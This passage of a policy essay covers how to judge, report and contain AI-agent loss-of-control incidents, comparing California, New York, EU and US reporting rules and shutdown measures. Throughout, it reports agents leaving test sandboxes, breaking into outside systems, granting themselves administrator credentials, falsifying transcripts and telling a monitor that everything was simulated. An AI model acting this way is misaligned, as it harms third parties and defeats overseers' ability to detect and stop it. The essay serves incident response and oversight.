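Publishing needs more proof than pausing, because nobody can fully withdraw a public accusation, but waiting for certainty leaves other potential victims exposed. Applying a separate standard to each claim helps with both problems. A good log is enough to announce that an intruder took data, but much more evidence is needed to say that a model tried to escape human control. According to The Indian Express, a stronger claim of loss of control would need further evidence that agents pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them or repeatedly break through controls. OpenAI's November disclosure about the unused email scripts, covered in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, took this approach by reporting the event while the cause was still uncertain.

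Investigators can usually wait until the danger has passed before assigning blame, so they have less excuse for getting it wrong. Aviation separates blame from safety work. According to Gomez and colleagues, Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules requires near-misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. An investigator can then act on a probable cause even if it would not justify punishing anyone.

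The amount of proof needed to assign blame also depends on who is being blamed. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do. According to the Indian Express, Narayanan and Kapoor would include unintended harm. Under such a rule, a victim would need to prove what the agent did and whose it was, but not what it was trying to achieve. The AISI case illustrates the difference between proving an agent's actions and proving its state of mind. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, yet GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent had violated GitHub's terms.

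The right repair depends on the cause. Mondaq warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI events as one kind of failure would lead to the wrong remedy. A network that someone left open needs better security, but a model that carries on after recognising a real victim also needs different training.

Resuming the system reverses the burden of proof, because the overseer now needs evidence that it is safe to run, not just a lack of evidence of danger. In the earlier example, the probability of a real escape was 29 per cent. If the second record would appear in 90 per cent of real escapes and 9 per cent of false reports, looking for it and finding nothing lowers that probability to about 4 per cent, which is still four times the threshold for a pause. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept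 pace with AI's capabilities. If that is right, many checks that find nothing deserve less weight than the one in this example.

Under the US agencies' guidance, operators should confirm before a restart that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. An agent was back on the internet by the day after OpenAI's July restart, which supports a demanding standard, but the standard can't be certainty. If a pause loses 1 unit a day, a 50-day pause loses as much as the shutdown, so the overseer should state early on what evidence would be enough to end the pause.

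### When the evidence conflicts

Sometimes the logs are damning while the agent's reasoning looks innocent. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated while its malicious package was running on 15 real systems. The two don't really conflict, because the logs are evidence of what happened and the reasoning is evidence of why. The overseer should stop the agent based on the logs and leave the question of motive open.

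An agent's written reasoning helps establish its motive only if a less innocent agent would have been likely to write something different. If an honestly mistaken agent and a reckless one are equally likely to write "this is a simulation", the sentence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's view of the motive. Reasoning that refers to something checkable is more useful. An agent that cites an instruction on a web page may have been hijacked, and the record of what it received should show whether the instruction was there. According to National Law Review, the US guidance recommends that people verify key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. Using an outside model guards against an AI reviewer that accepts a related model's excuses too readily.

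When an agent's reasoning describes an alarming plan but the logs contain no sign that it acted, investigators should check whether the logs would have recorded the action. If so, the agent probably did not carry out its plan, and the case may be a near-miss.

A report of a grave event is harder to judge when re-runs fail to reproduce it. Suppose the two independent records have raised the probability that the report is true to 80 per cent, and investigators then see 20 clean re-runs. If a model that did what was reported would repeat it in 8.2 per cent of runs, as in AISI's pooled July figure, the chance of 20 clean runs is 18 per cent. If the report is false and the model would never do such a thing, all 20 runs are certain to be clean. The probability that the report is true therefore falls to about 42 per cent. With a repeat rate of only 1 per cent, it falls only to 77 per cent. These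 figures assume that the re-runs match the original conditions and that, if the report is false, the model would never produce the behaviour in a re-run. If either assumption is wrong, clean runs are weaker evidence against the report.

When deciding whether the event happened, investigators should usually give the original logs more weight than a failed reproduction, unless the behaviour would have been common and the test closely matched the original conditions. Failed reproductions are more useful for estimating how often the behaviour will recur. The original conditions are often impossible to recreate by the time anyone asks for a test. In an abstract published by NIST (2026) for its May workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warned that investigations of AI agents fail unless the operator captured what is needed for reproduction before the incident. *Incident Analysis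 for AI Agents* (2025) groups what investigators need to test possible causes into three categories: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. An operator that kept none of these can't fairly cite a failed reproduction in its defence.

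## Reporting rules: who must be told what, and when

The first laws on reporting AI incidents mostly apply only after someone has been hurt or a very large sum of money has been lost. Neither had happened in most of the known cases from 2026, so these laws mostly did not require the operators who told their victims or the public to do so. Some guidance also covers harmless incidents, but following it is voluntary.

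### The laws

California's law, SB 53, is already in force. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury
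- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, for example because a model evaded its developer's control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it

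Legislators amended this list to limit some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Act does not define "loss of control", but the injury requirement makes the definition matter less.

Only the deception category can cover an incident in which nobody was harmed, and it is hard to apply. In the Hugging Face intrusion, some agents falsified entries in their transcripts. The test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exemption for evaluations might not apply. But METR found that the agents were preparing to fool an imagined scoring program, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer. It is even more debatable whether such crude experiments show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

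If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Outside the deception category, this deadline applies only after some harm has occurred, because an event without harm does not qualify as a critical safety incident.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause mentions only developers with annual revenues above $500 million, although smaller developers of equally powerful models have the same duty to report.

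New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March, follows California's law on some key definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the four kinds of reportable incident closely match California's, and in both states loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

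The more important difference may be what triggers the deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the version signed in December 2025 also required a report when a company reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. California's 15 days run from discovery. A reasonable-belief rule gives a developer less room to wait, because it can know within an hour that its agent altered a log but take weeks to decide whether this demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe.

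The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places a similar duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. To count as serious, an incident must involve one of the harms listed in the Act, which include death, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines of two to 15 days. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside system. This category is the closest the Code comes to covering a control incident, but the Act's definition still requires one of the listed harms.

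The table compares these three laws with the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Control incident or near-miss |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Publication as early as feasible |
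| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; another authority for the 24-hour notice | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Affected parties, NIST, NSA and the public |
| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary; reports are exempt from public-records requests | Yearly reports from 2028 | No general duty to publish incident reports | Details that the operator considers appropriate |
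| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Control incident without harm | Only in the deception category | Only in the deception category | Doubtful | Yes |
| Near-miss | No | No | Only as background in a report on a serious incident | Yes |

The New York penalties come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), which was published before the final amendment. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so a victim cannot sue under it for not being told.

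Federal rules are less settled. A 2022 law on cyber incidents, known as CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to notify CISA within 72 hours of discovering a covered incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). CISA missed the May 2026 date as well, and The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* attributes further changes to an industry backlash. If an AI agent broke into a company that ran critical infrastructure, the duty to report would fall on that company, not on the agent's developer. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

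### The voluntary practices and OpenAI's scheme

The last three of the ten US practices deal with reporting. Under practice 8, as National Law Review describes it, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it only passed through. In the Hugging Face case, this would include the Modal customer whose machine the agents used. Operators should also give timelines and transcripts to the affected parties' responders.

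Under practice 9, operators first meet their legal duties, then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a report that covers only the compromised systems would read like an account of any other cyberattack. Under practice 10, operators also publish details where appropriate. National Law Review also recommends a forensic audit by an independent third party.

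Voluntary practices can still have legal effects. National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It also advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, because the practices do not address legal privilege (the right to keep some communications with lawyers confidential). That advice conflicts with giving transcripts to a victim, who may sue.

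SB 53 also lets California designate federal guidance as an acceptable substitute for its own reporting rules if the guidance is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the substitute would then break state law if it didn't follow the guidance. The October practices would probably need firm deadlines before California could designate them.

OpenAI announced its own disclosure system in September 2026 and, as The Indian Express reports, revealed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour at the same time. That description covers far more than injury or a billion-dollar loss. In November, for example, OpenAI disclosed a harmless event, involving email scripts that its agent never ran, which the laws would probably not have required it to report. The weakness of any such scheme is that the company selects the cases. Readers can check the ones it publishes but cannot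 tell how many it left out, and the company can tighten its criteria after a month with many incidents.

The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the US practices in TechRadar argues that they neglect victims. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, yet the practices are written mainly for organisations that do. He notes that the practices call for a laboratory to revoke only the credentials under its own control, which leaves victims to find and revoke theirs. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so in the cases with the longest delays in 2026, a victim that did the same would have deleted its evidence before it was notified.

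He sells security services to potential victims, and practice 8 helps them more than his article implies, since it includes sharing transcripts. But his main objection is sound. A victim needs to know what to preserve and which access to cut off, and advice written for the laboratory doesn't cover that. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov. Such terms wouldn't cover every victim, because an agent that leaves a test can enter the systems of a company that has no contract with its developer.

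### A harmless break-in under each regime

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an agent in a large developer's hacking test finds a way onto the internet. It logs in to a small haulage company's server with a leaked password, reads some file names and leaves without changing anything. The developer finds the session in its records on 11 March.

In California, the developer probably has nothing to report, because nobody was injured and the agent used a technical flaw rather than deception. If the agent had also altered its logs to hide the session, the deception category might apply, and a report would then be due by 26 March. The developer would be the first to judge whether it applied. In either case, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the haulage company.

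The result in New York would probably be the same, except that a report would be due by 14 March if the case qualified. In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have until 16 March to report the login if it considered it a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer could reasonably conclude that the login was not serious because it damaged nothing.

Under the US practices, this is a control incident. The developer should tell the haulage company, give its responders a timeline and the transcript, inform the centres at NIST and NSA, and publish as much as is appropriate. If a network filter had blocked the agent before it reached the server, the event would be a near-miss, and the practices would still encourage the developer to share it with the two centres.

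Data-protection law could add reporting duties if the server held personal information, but the AI laws may well not require the developer to tell anyone. The haulage company can't be relied on to report the intrusion itself, because it has little reason to look for one if the agent changes nothing.

Shorter deadlines would not help much. In the 2026 cases, most of the delay came before the operator noticed the incident, and deadlines that run from discovery do not limit that period. In the example, California's deadline is 12 days later than New York's, which would hardly matter to the haulage company if the developer had taken six months to search its records.

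### What a report should contain

California's reporting form must cover four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York will ask for the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These are enough to open a file, but a stranger could not use them to check whether the report was true. For that, a report would also need:

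- the exact model version, because even a model's immediate successor may behave differently in a re-run
- the agent's instructions word for word, including standing instructions and any messages from other agents
- its permissions: the tools, accounts and network access that the operator had given it
- which safeguards were on and which were off
- the limit it crossed, and either where the operator had stated that limit or why the agent should have inferred it
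- when the event began, when somebody first detected it, and how
- which records survive, who holds them, and whether the agent could have altered them
- the current status: whether the agent, anything it started or any stolen credentials are still active, and how the operator checked

Eurasia Review recommends a similar record that also states the conditions under which the operator resumed testing and separates what people observed from what they suspect the agent intended. Readers could then accept the observations while rejecting the suspicions about intent. In September, for example, Anthropic revised its account of its models' beliefs without having to withdraw its account of which systems they had entered.

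The record should also include the test environment's configuration. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* compares this to the change records that engineers keep for ordinary software, which list the version that ran, its configuration and who approved it. Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. If each disclosure had included the scenario's name and version, outsiders could have seen the connection, and other customers would have known which of their old runs to search.

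Some of these fields are unsafe to publish. A stolen password or a working attack should go only to the people who must fix the problem. The operator could still publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An investigator who later gets the file can then confirm that it has not changed since the report. The fingerprint would not show whether the agent had tampered with the file before then.

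### Severity and timing

NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set their own severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. They suggest basing the scores on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but leave a common scoring system to future work. Until one exists, one company may rate an incident as severe when another would rate it as moderate, and a public authority cannot rank reports from different companies.

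Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a more detailed list, reproduced in the slides of *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident*, that includes how far people can remedy the harm, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how often it occurs. These factors work well for a faulty medical device or a discriminatory hiring tool, but less well for an agent that has left its sandbox without doing any damage, because there is no harm to measure.

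A scale for control incidents therefore needs a second score for how much control the operator has lost. Suppose one agent deletes a shared folder by mistake and stops when told, while another damages nothing but holds administrator passwords and may still be running. The first scores higher for harm and the second for loss of control. If the higher score sets the deadline, the second agent's operator would have to send an early warning even though the agent had caused no damage.

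An early warning will contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face did. The EU's Code therefore calls for a short initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports but does not require them to, so a developer could meet its deadline with a report that has little detail and never complete it.

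The first notice should mark unknown fields as unknown, because readers may assume a blank means there is nothing to report. Later versions should keep the earlier text so that anyone can see what changed.

### Channels for outsiders and employees

A victim may discover an intrusion before the operator does, as Hugging Face did, so the October practices advise operators to give outsiders a way to report control incidents. CISA, one of the agencies that wrote this advice, had already seen an undefined reporting channel fail. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher found the agency's cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem in May 2026 when a journalist asked about it.

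In July, CISA and four allied authorities published advice for software vendors that, if followed, would have prevented much of this. They recommend that vendors publish their contact details in a standard place, keep security reports separate from customer support, and acknowledge each report, ideally within two or three business days. Vendors should also promise not to use anti-hacking laws against researchers who act in good faith, and avoid blanket confidentiality agreements.

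An AI developer can follow all this advice and still never be warned, because the victim may not know whose agent it was, as Hugging Face at first did not. A shared channel would help. A victim could submit the account names, machine names and times in its logs, and every developer would have to search its own records for them. OpenAI and Hugging Face did something similar by hand when they compared records in July. SC Media's *One report, many missions* makes a similar argument about ordinary cyberattacks, which often can be recognised as a single campaign only when somebody combines several victims' reports.

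California has part of such a channel. Members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. However, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A member of the public must also explain why the event is a critical safety incident, which is difficult without knowing which model was involved or what it was told to do.

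SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In court, an employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

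Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. These rules could have helped in a case like OpenAI's, where responders described the agents' message board in June but senior staff did not grasp its significance. But the intrusion followed within about two weeks, so a quarterly summary would have arrived too late.

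These protections have gaps. The engineer who notices strange network traffic may not be a covered employee, depending on their job. California's older whistleblower law, which applies to reports of legal violations more generally, may still protect them. SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out the company that an agent has broken into, so an employee who warned the haulage company directly would need protection from elsewhere.

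### Whether compulsion would discourage searching

A slide deck from NIST's workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The usual argument for making reporting compulsory is that companies have good reasons to keep quiet. Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* (2022), which deals with cloud security, lists financial cost, damage to reputation and legal liability. A company that discloses voluntarily also looks worse than a competitor that says nothing. California's legislators concluded that voluntary reporting by developers had not been consistent or sufficient across the industry.

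Opponents worry that mandatory reporting will make companies search their old transcripts less thoroughly for incidents. SB 53 penalizes failing to report an incident, not having one, so a large developer that finds a reportable incident takes on a legal duty it could have avoided by not looking.

Fines are probably a minor factor in a company's decision to report. A million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 can fine. Bad publicity and lawsuits from victims could cost far more. Reporting confidentially to an authority reduces the bad publicity, and *One report, many missions* suggests that a company should face no extra liability because of how the government later shares its report.

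The duty to warn victims should be separate from confidential reporting and have its own short deadline, because victims may need to act immediately, for example by changing a password. Lawmakers could also bar victims from using the report itself as evidence while still letting them sue over the damage. A company would then gain nothing in court by withholding facts that the victim's own logs might reveal anyway.

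None of these protections gives a company a reason to search. A law could require developers to keep transcripts for a set period, search them at regular intervals and state how many runs they searched and how. These details would distinguish a developer that reported no incidents after searching a hundred runs from one that reported none after searching a hundred million. Smaller laboratories would find this expensive, an objection that Eurasia Review raises to careful reporting in general. To reduce the burden, it proposes common templates, shared evaluation facilities and narrow disclosure rules.

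Near-misses are better suited to voluntary sharing, at least at first, because they are far more common than incidents and harder to define. A legal duty to report every foreseeable risk could overwhelm an authority with trivial notices. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how information-sharing and reporting guidance should address AI incidents, and to set up a community where organisations exchange lessons. Sharing across borders also matters, because a developer, a tester and a victim may be in three different countries. Eurasia Review points out that governments could agree on what a near-miss report should contain without first agreeing on the same AI laws.

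## Containing and shutting down a system its operator can still reach

An operator that still controls the machines can stop the agent, but has to decide how much other work to stop at the same time. The table lists eight measures, roughly from the least disruptive and easiest to undo to the most disruptive.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
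| Slow the agent | Long series of actions that nobody has had time to check | The agent, with all its access | Slower work; quick to undo |
| Require approval for risky actions | Listed actions, if the approver refuses | Any harmful action that is not on the list | Staff time; quick to undo |
| Withdraw its credentials | New logins with those credentials | The agent, some open sessions, and credentials nobody knows it has | Breaks other work that shares the credentials; the operator must issue new ones |
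| Cut its network access | New contact with other systems | The agent itself, and anything it has started elsewhere | Tasks that need the network fail; quick to undo |
| End the run | That one attempt | Other runs, and any files or programs the agent left behind | Loses unfinished work and, unless someone has copied it, the machine's memory |
| Stop all runs of the model | Every agent the operator runs on that model | Agents on other models | Halts all research and services that use the model; restarting can take weeks |
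| Withdraw the model from users | Customers' use | The operator's internal use | Lost income and broken products; customers may not return |
| Restrict the weights | New runs from the copies the operator has found | Copies it has not found | Blocks research on the model, including the investigation; reversible if the operator keeps a copy |

An operator doesn't have to take these measures in order, and a severe measure can fail to prevent something that a milder one would. On 19 July 2026, for example, agents running on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion found a signing key that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store. OpenAI reports that the agents who found the key used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Replacing the key would have prevented this, but stopping every run of the model behind most of the intrusion would not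 have.

Revoking an agent's credential also disrupts any other agents that share it. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential, so revoking it affected all of them. TechRadar recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential, which an operator could cancel without disturbing anything else.

Withdrawing a model from users is much more disruptive than delaying its release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. After the July intrusion, OpenAI locked down the internal research model, which had no customers. It said the incident had not affected the availability of its products, although one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the intrusion with its usual safeguards reduced.

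### The US agencies' practices

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to prepare by writing down how they intend to respond to defined scenarios, and by building tools that enforce those responses automatically and can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. According to National Law Review's summary, practices 5 to 7 cover evidence, shutdown and recovery.

Under practice 5, operators preserve the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), the computing environment and the network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. They also keep a record of actions that safeguards rejected, which can show what the agent was trying to do before it found a way through. Logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. Investigators should check whether similar agents took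 part or got past the same controls.

Practice 6 calls for automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. The agencies treat these differently, presumably because a similar agent may not have misbehaved. The Vanguard USA reports that the triggers should include failed controls as well as unintended activity. Operators then revoke any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild the systems it compromised and close off any way it could return, such as hidden code or secret communication channels.

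Practice 7 applies before a restart. Operators do the following:

1. Rebuild from verified versions of the weights, the agent's software, its tools and their settings.
2. Fix the flaws that the agent exploited, or report them to whoever can.
3. Confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown tools work.
4. Check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
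5. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write a report on what happened.

If the incident occurred during training, recovery should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a training run which contributed to the company's internal model had rewarded complex cheating. Resuming such a run from the latest checkpoint would keep whatever the model had learned. Penalising the model for writing about cheating might teach it to cheat without writing about it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids both problems, but only if the developer has kept one.

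The fourth step is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI blocked one route in early July, and agents found another the day after testing resumed. Replaying the first incident would probably have shown that the repair worked without revealing the second route. Finding other routes requires a deliberate search, and the agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them.

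### Stopping quickly without losing the evidence

Ending a run can erase the machine's memory, but leaving the agent running to preserve evidence gives it time to do more harm or alter the records. Evidence also disappears over time. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue discusses cases where employees used AI tools without approval. Firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first. Anything the user does afterwards may overwrite evidence that exists only in the computer's memory. She adds that companies asked for logs have sometimes replied three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them.

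An automatic shutdown tool should save the evidence for its decision at the moment it acts. SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* gives the example of a system that isolated part of a company's network because a model had scored the traffic as suspicious. The isolation worked as designed, but six hours later reviewers could not tell which traffic had triggered it, because the company had kept neither the score nor the traffic records. As a result, nobody could show that the isolation had been justified or decide when it was safe to reverse it.

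Responders can often reduce the conflict between stopping an agent quickly and preserving evidence by cutting the network first, then freezing the machine, copying its memory and disk, and ending the run. If the agent is already attacking the system that hosts it, there may be no time for this, and it is better to lose the contents of memory than control of the host.

Copies of the logs make that choice easier. If a record of each action goes immediately to a separate system the agent can't access, responders can end the run at once and lose only what was in memory. Ordinary logs don't contain all the useful evidence, though. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence to collect before the system changes: the instructions and context, the available tools, the actions and decisions, the chain of authority behind them, the outputs and where they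 went, and the configuration. The chain of authority would have been particularly useful in the July intrusion, where agents gave each other assignments.

Keeping transcripts can conflict with privacy law, because they may contain personal data that the law requires a company to delete. National Law Review advises lawyers to settle that conflict before an incident.

OpenAI's response on 20 July shows why responders should copy files before cleaning up. The company preserved its agents' files from an outside storage account when it removed them from public view, and those files provided the first link to Hugging Face. If responders had only deleted the files, OpenAI might have contained the attack on its own network without learning what its agents had done elsewhere.

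### When oversight is slower than the agent

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation often model a system as a loop. A controller, either a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives information about what the process is doing. Barrett and colleagues apply this approach to AI. Control is lost when the system moves outside its safety limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

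In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse an imaginary AI developer that uses coding agents on its own systems, with safeguards reconstructed from companies' public documents. Under their definition, control is lost when people cannot constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes soon enough to prevent serious harm, so a shutdown that works but comes too late is a failure. The problems they identify include a 30-minute monitoring delay, which may be long compared with how fast agents act, and more code changes than human reviewers can check.

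The July intrusion gives a rough idea of how much agents can do before they are stopped. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July, an average of 5.3 a minute. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the two steps take the full hour, agents working at the 11 July average rate would take about 320 actions in that time. This is probably an underestimate, because the count covers only recovered actions and the agents were busier at some times of day than others.

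OpenAI has since made the last stage much faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing a response. Once somebody decides to stop a job, generation ends within 35 seconds, during which the model could take about three actions at the July rate. The delay exists because the software stores permissions for a short time. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

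Most of the remaining delay therefore comes from waiting for people to act, and OpenAI is trying to shorten that too. The monitoring model can itself order Control Room to stop a job. In August the company was also working on a way to terminate evaluations if nobody answered an alert, and it eventually wanted shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. An automatic monitor will stop some harmless work and miss some harmful work. Anthropic's monitor missed harmful work when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. Slowing the agent, for example to one action a minute, is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't depend on the monitor being right.

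Someone must also have the authority to use fast tools. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents named nobody with the power to pause or restrict a system. The documents named one role that could expand a model's deployment, but none that could reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have such people without disclosing them. OpenAI promised in August to clarify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. That would settle the question inside the company, but outsiders couldn't check the answer unless OpenAI published it.

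To address the delay, Carlucci and colleagues would require safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities at all times, with rules for what happens if they fall behind. They also want developers to keep checking that safeguards work in practice, because routine changes can slowly weaken them. For example, a company may let agents run certain commands without approval and add to the list whenever staff find approvals inconvenient. Each addition may be reasonable, but eventually very few commands need approval.

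### When nobody can afford to switch it off

A working off switch is of little use if switching the system off would do more harm than leaving it on. Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers worry less about a sudden escape than about society gradually coming to depend on AI. It is already hazardous for people's well-being to depend on a system that nobody controls any longer, even if the system has done no damage.

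AI developers are building this kind of dependence into their own defences. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, stopping all runs of that model also switches off the monitor. That would leave everything else the company was watching unmonitored, just when it had reason to suspect a problem.

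If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, it blocks all model requests until it recovers. This is the right default for a research agent, because the agent cannot free itself by disabling Control Room. But if the same rule applied to models that defended the network, anyone who disabled Control Room would also disable those defences.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers assess such connections across the whole organisation instead of testing only the model. For each system, the operator needs a list of the services that would fail without it, and a fallback such as an older model, a simpler program or trained staff. The operator should also rehearse switching to the fallback, because one that nobody has used for two years may not work. Monitoring needs a fallback from a different model family. These arrangements cost money in normal times, but they make a shutdown less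 disruptive, so an overseer needs less proof before ordering one.

### The pauses of 2026

AISI had the simplest case. It ended every run within an hour of noticing the outgoing data on 28 July, and isolated the infrastructure. Nobody depended on the tests, so stopping them caused little disruption. But ending the runs could not remove the accounts and messages that AISI's agents had left on GitHub.

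OpenAI's first response was much longer. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled the 311 storage areas that agents had used as message boards, and initially cut off outside network access for research workloads that used the same kind of sandbox. It also paused research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. A blanket pause also stops work that might solve the problem. OpenAI then reviewed each workload separately before allowing it to resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first.

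On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August.

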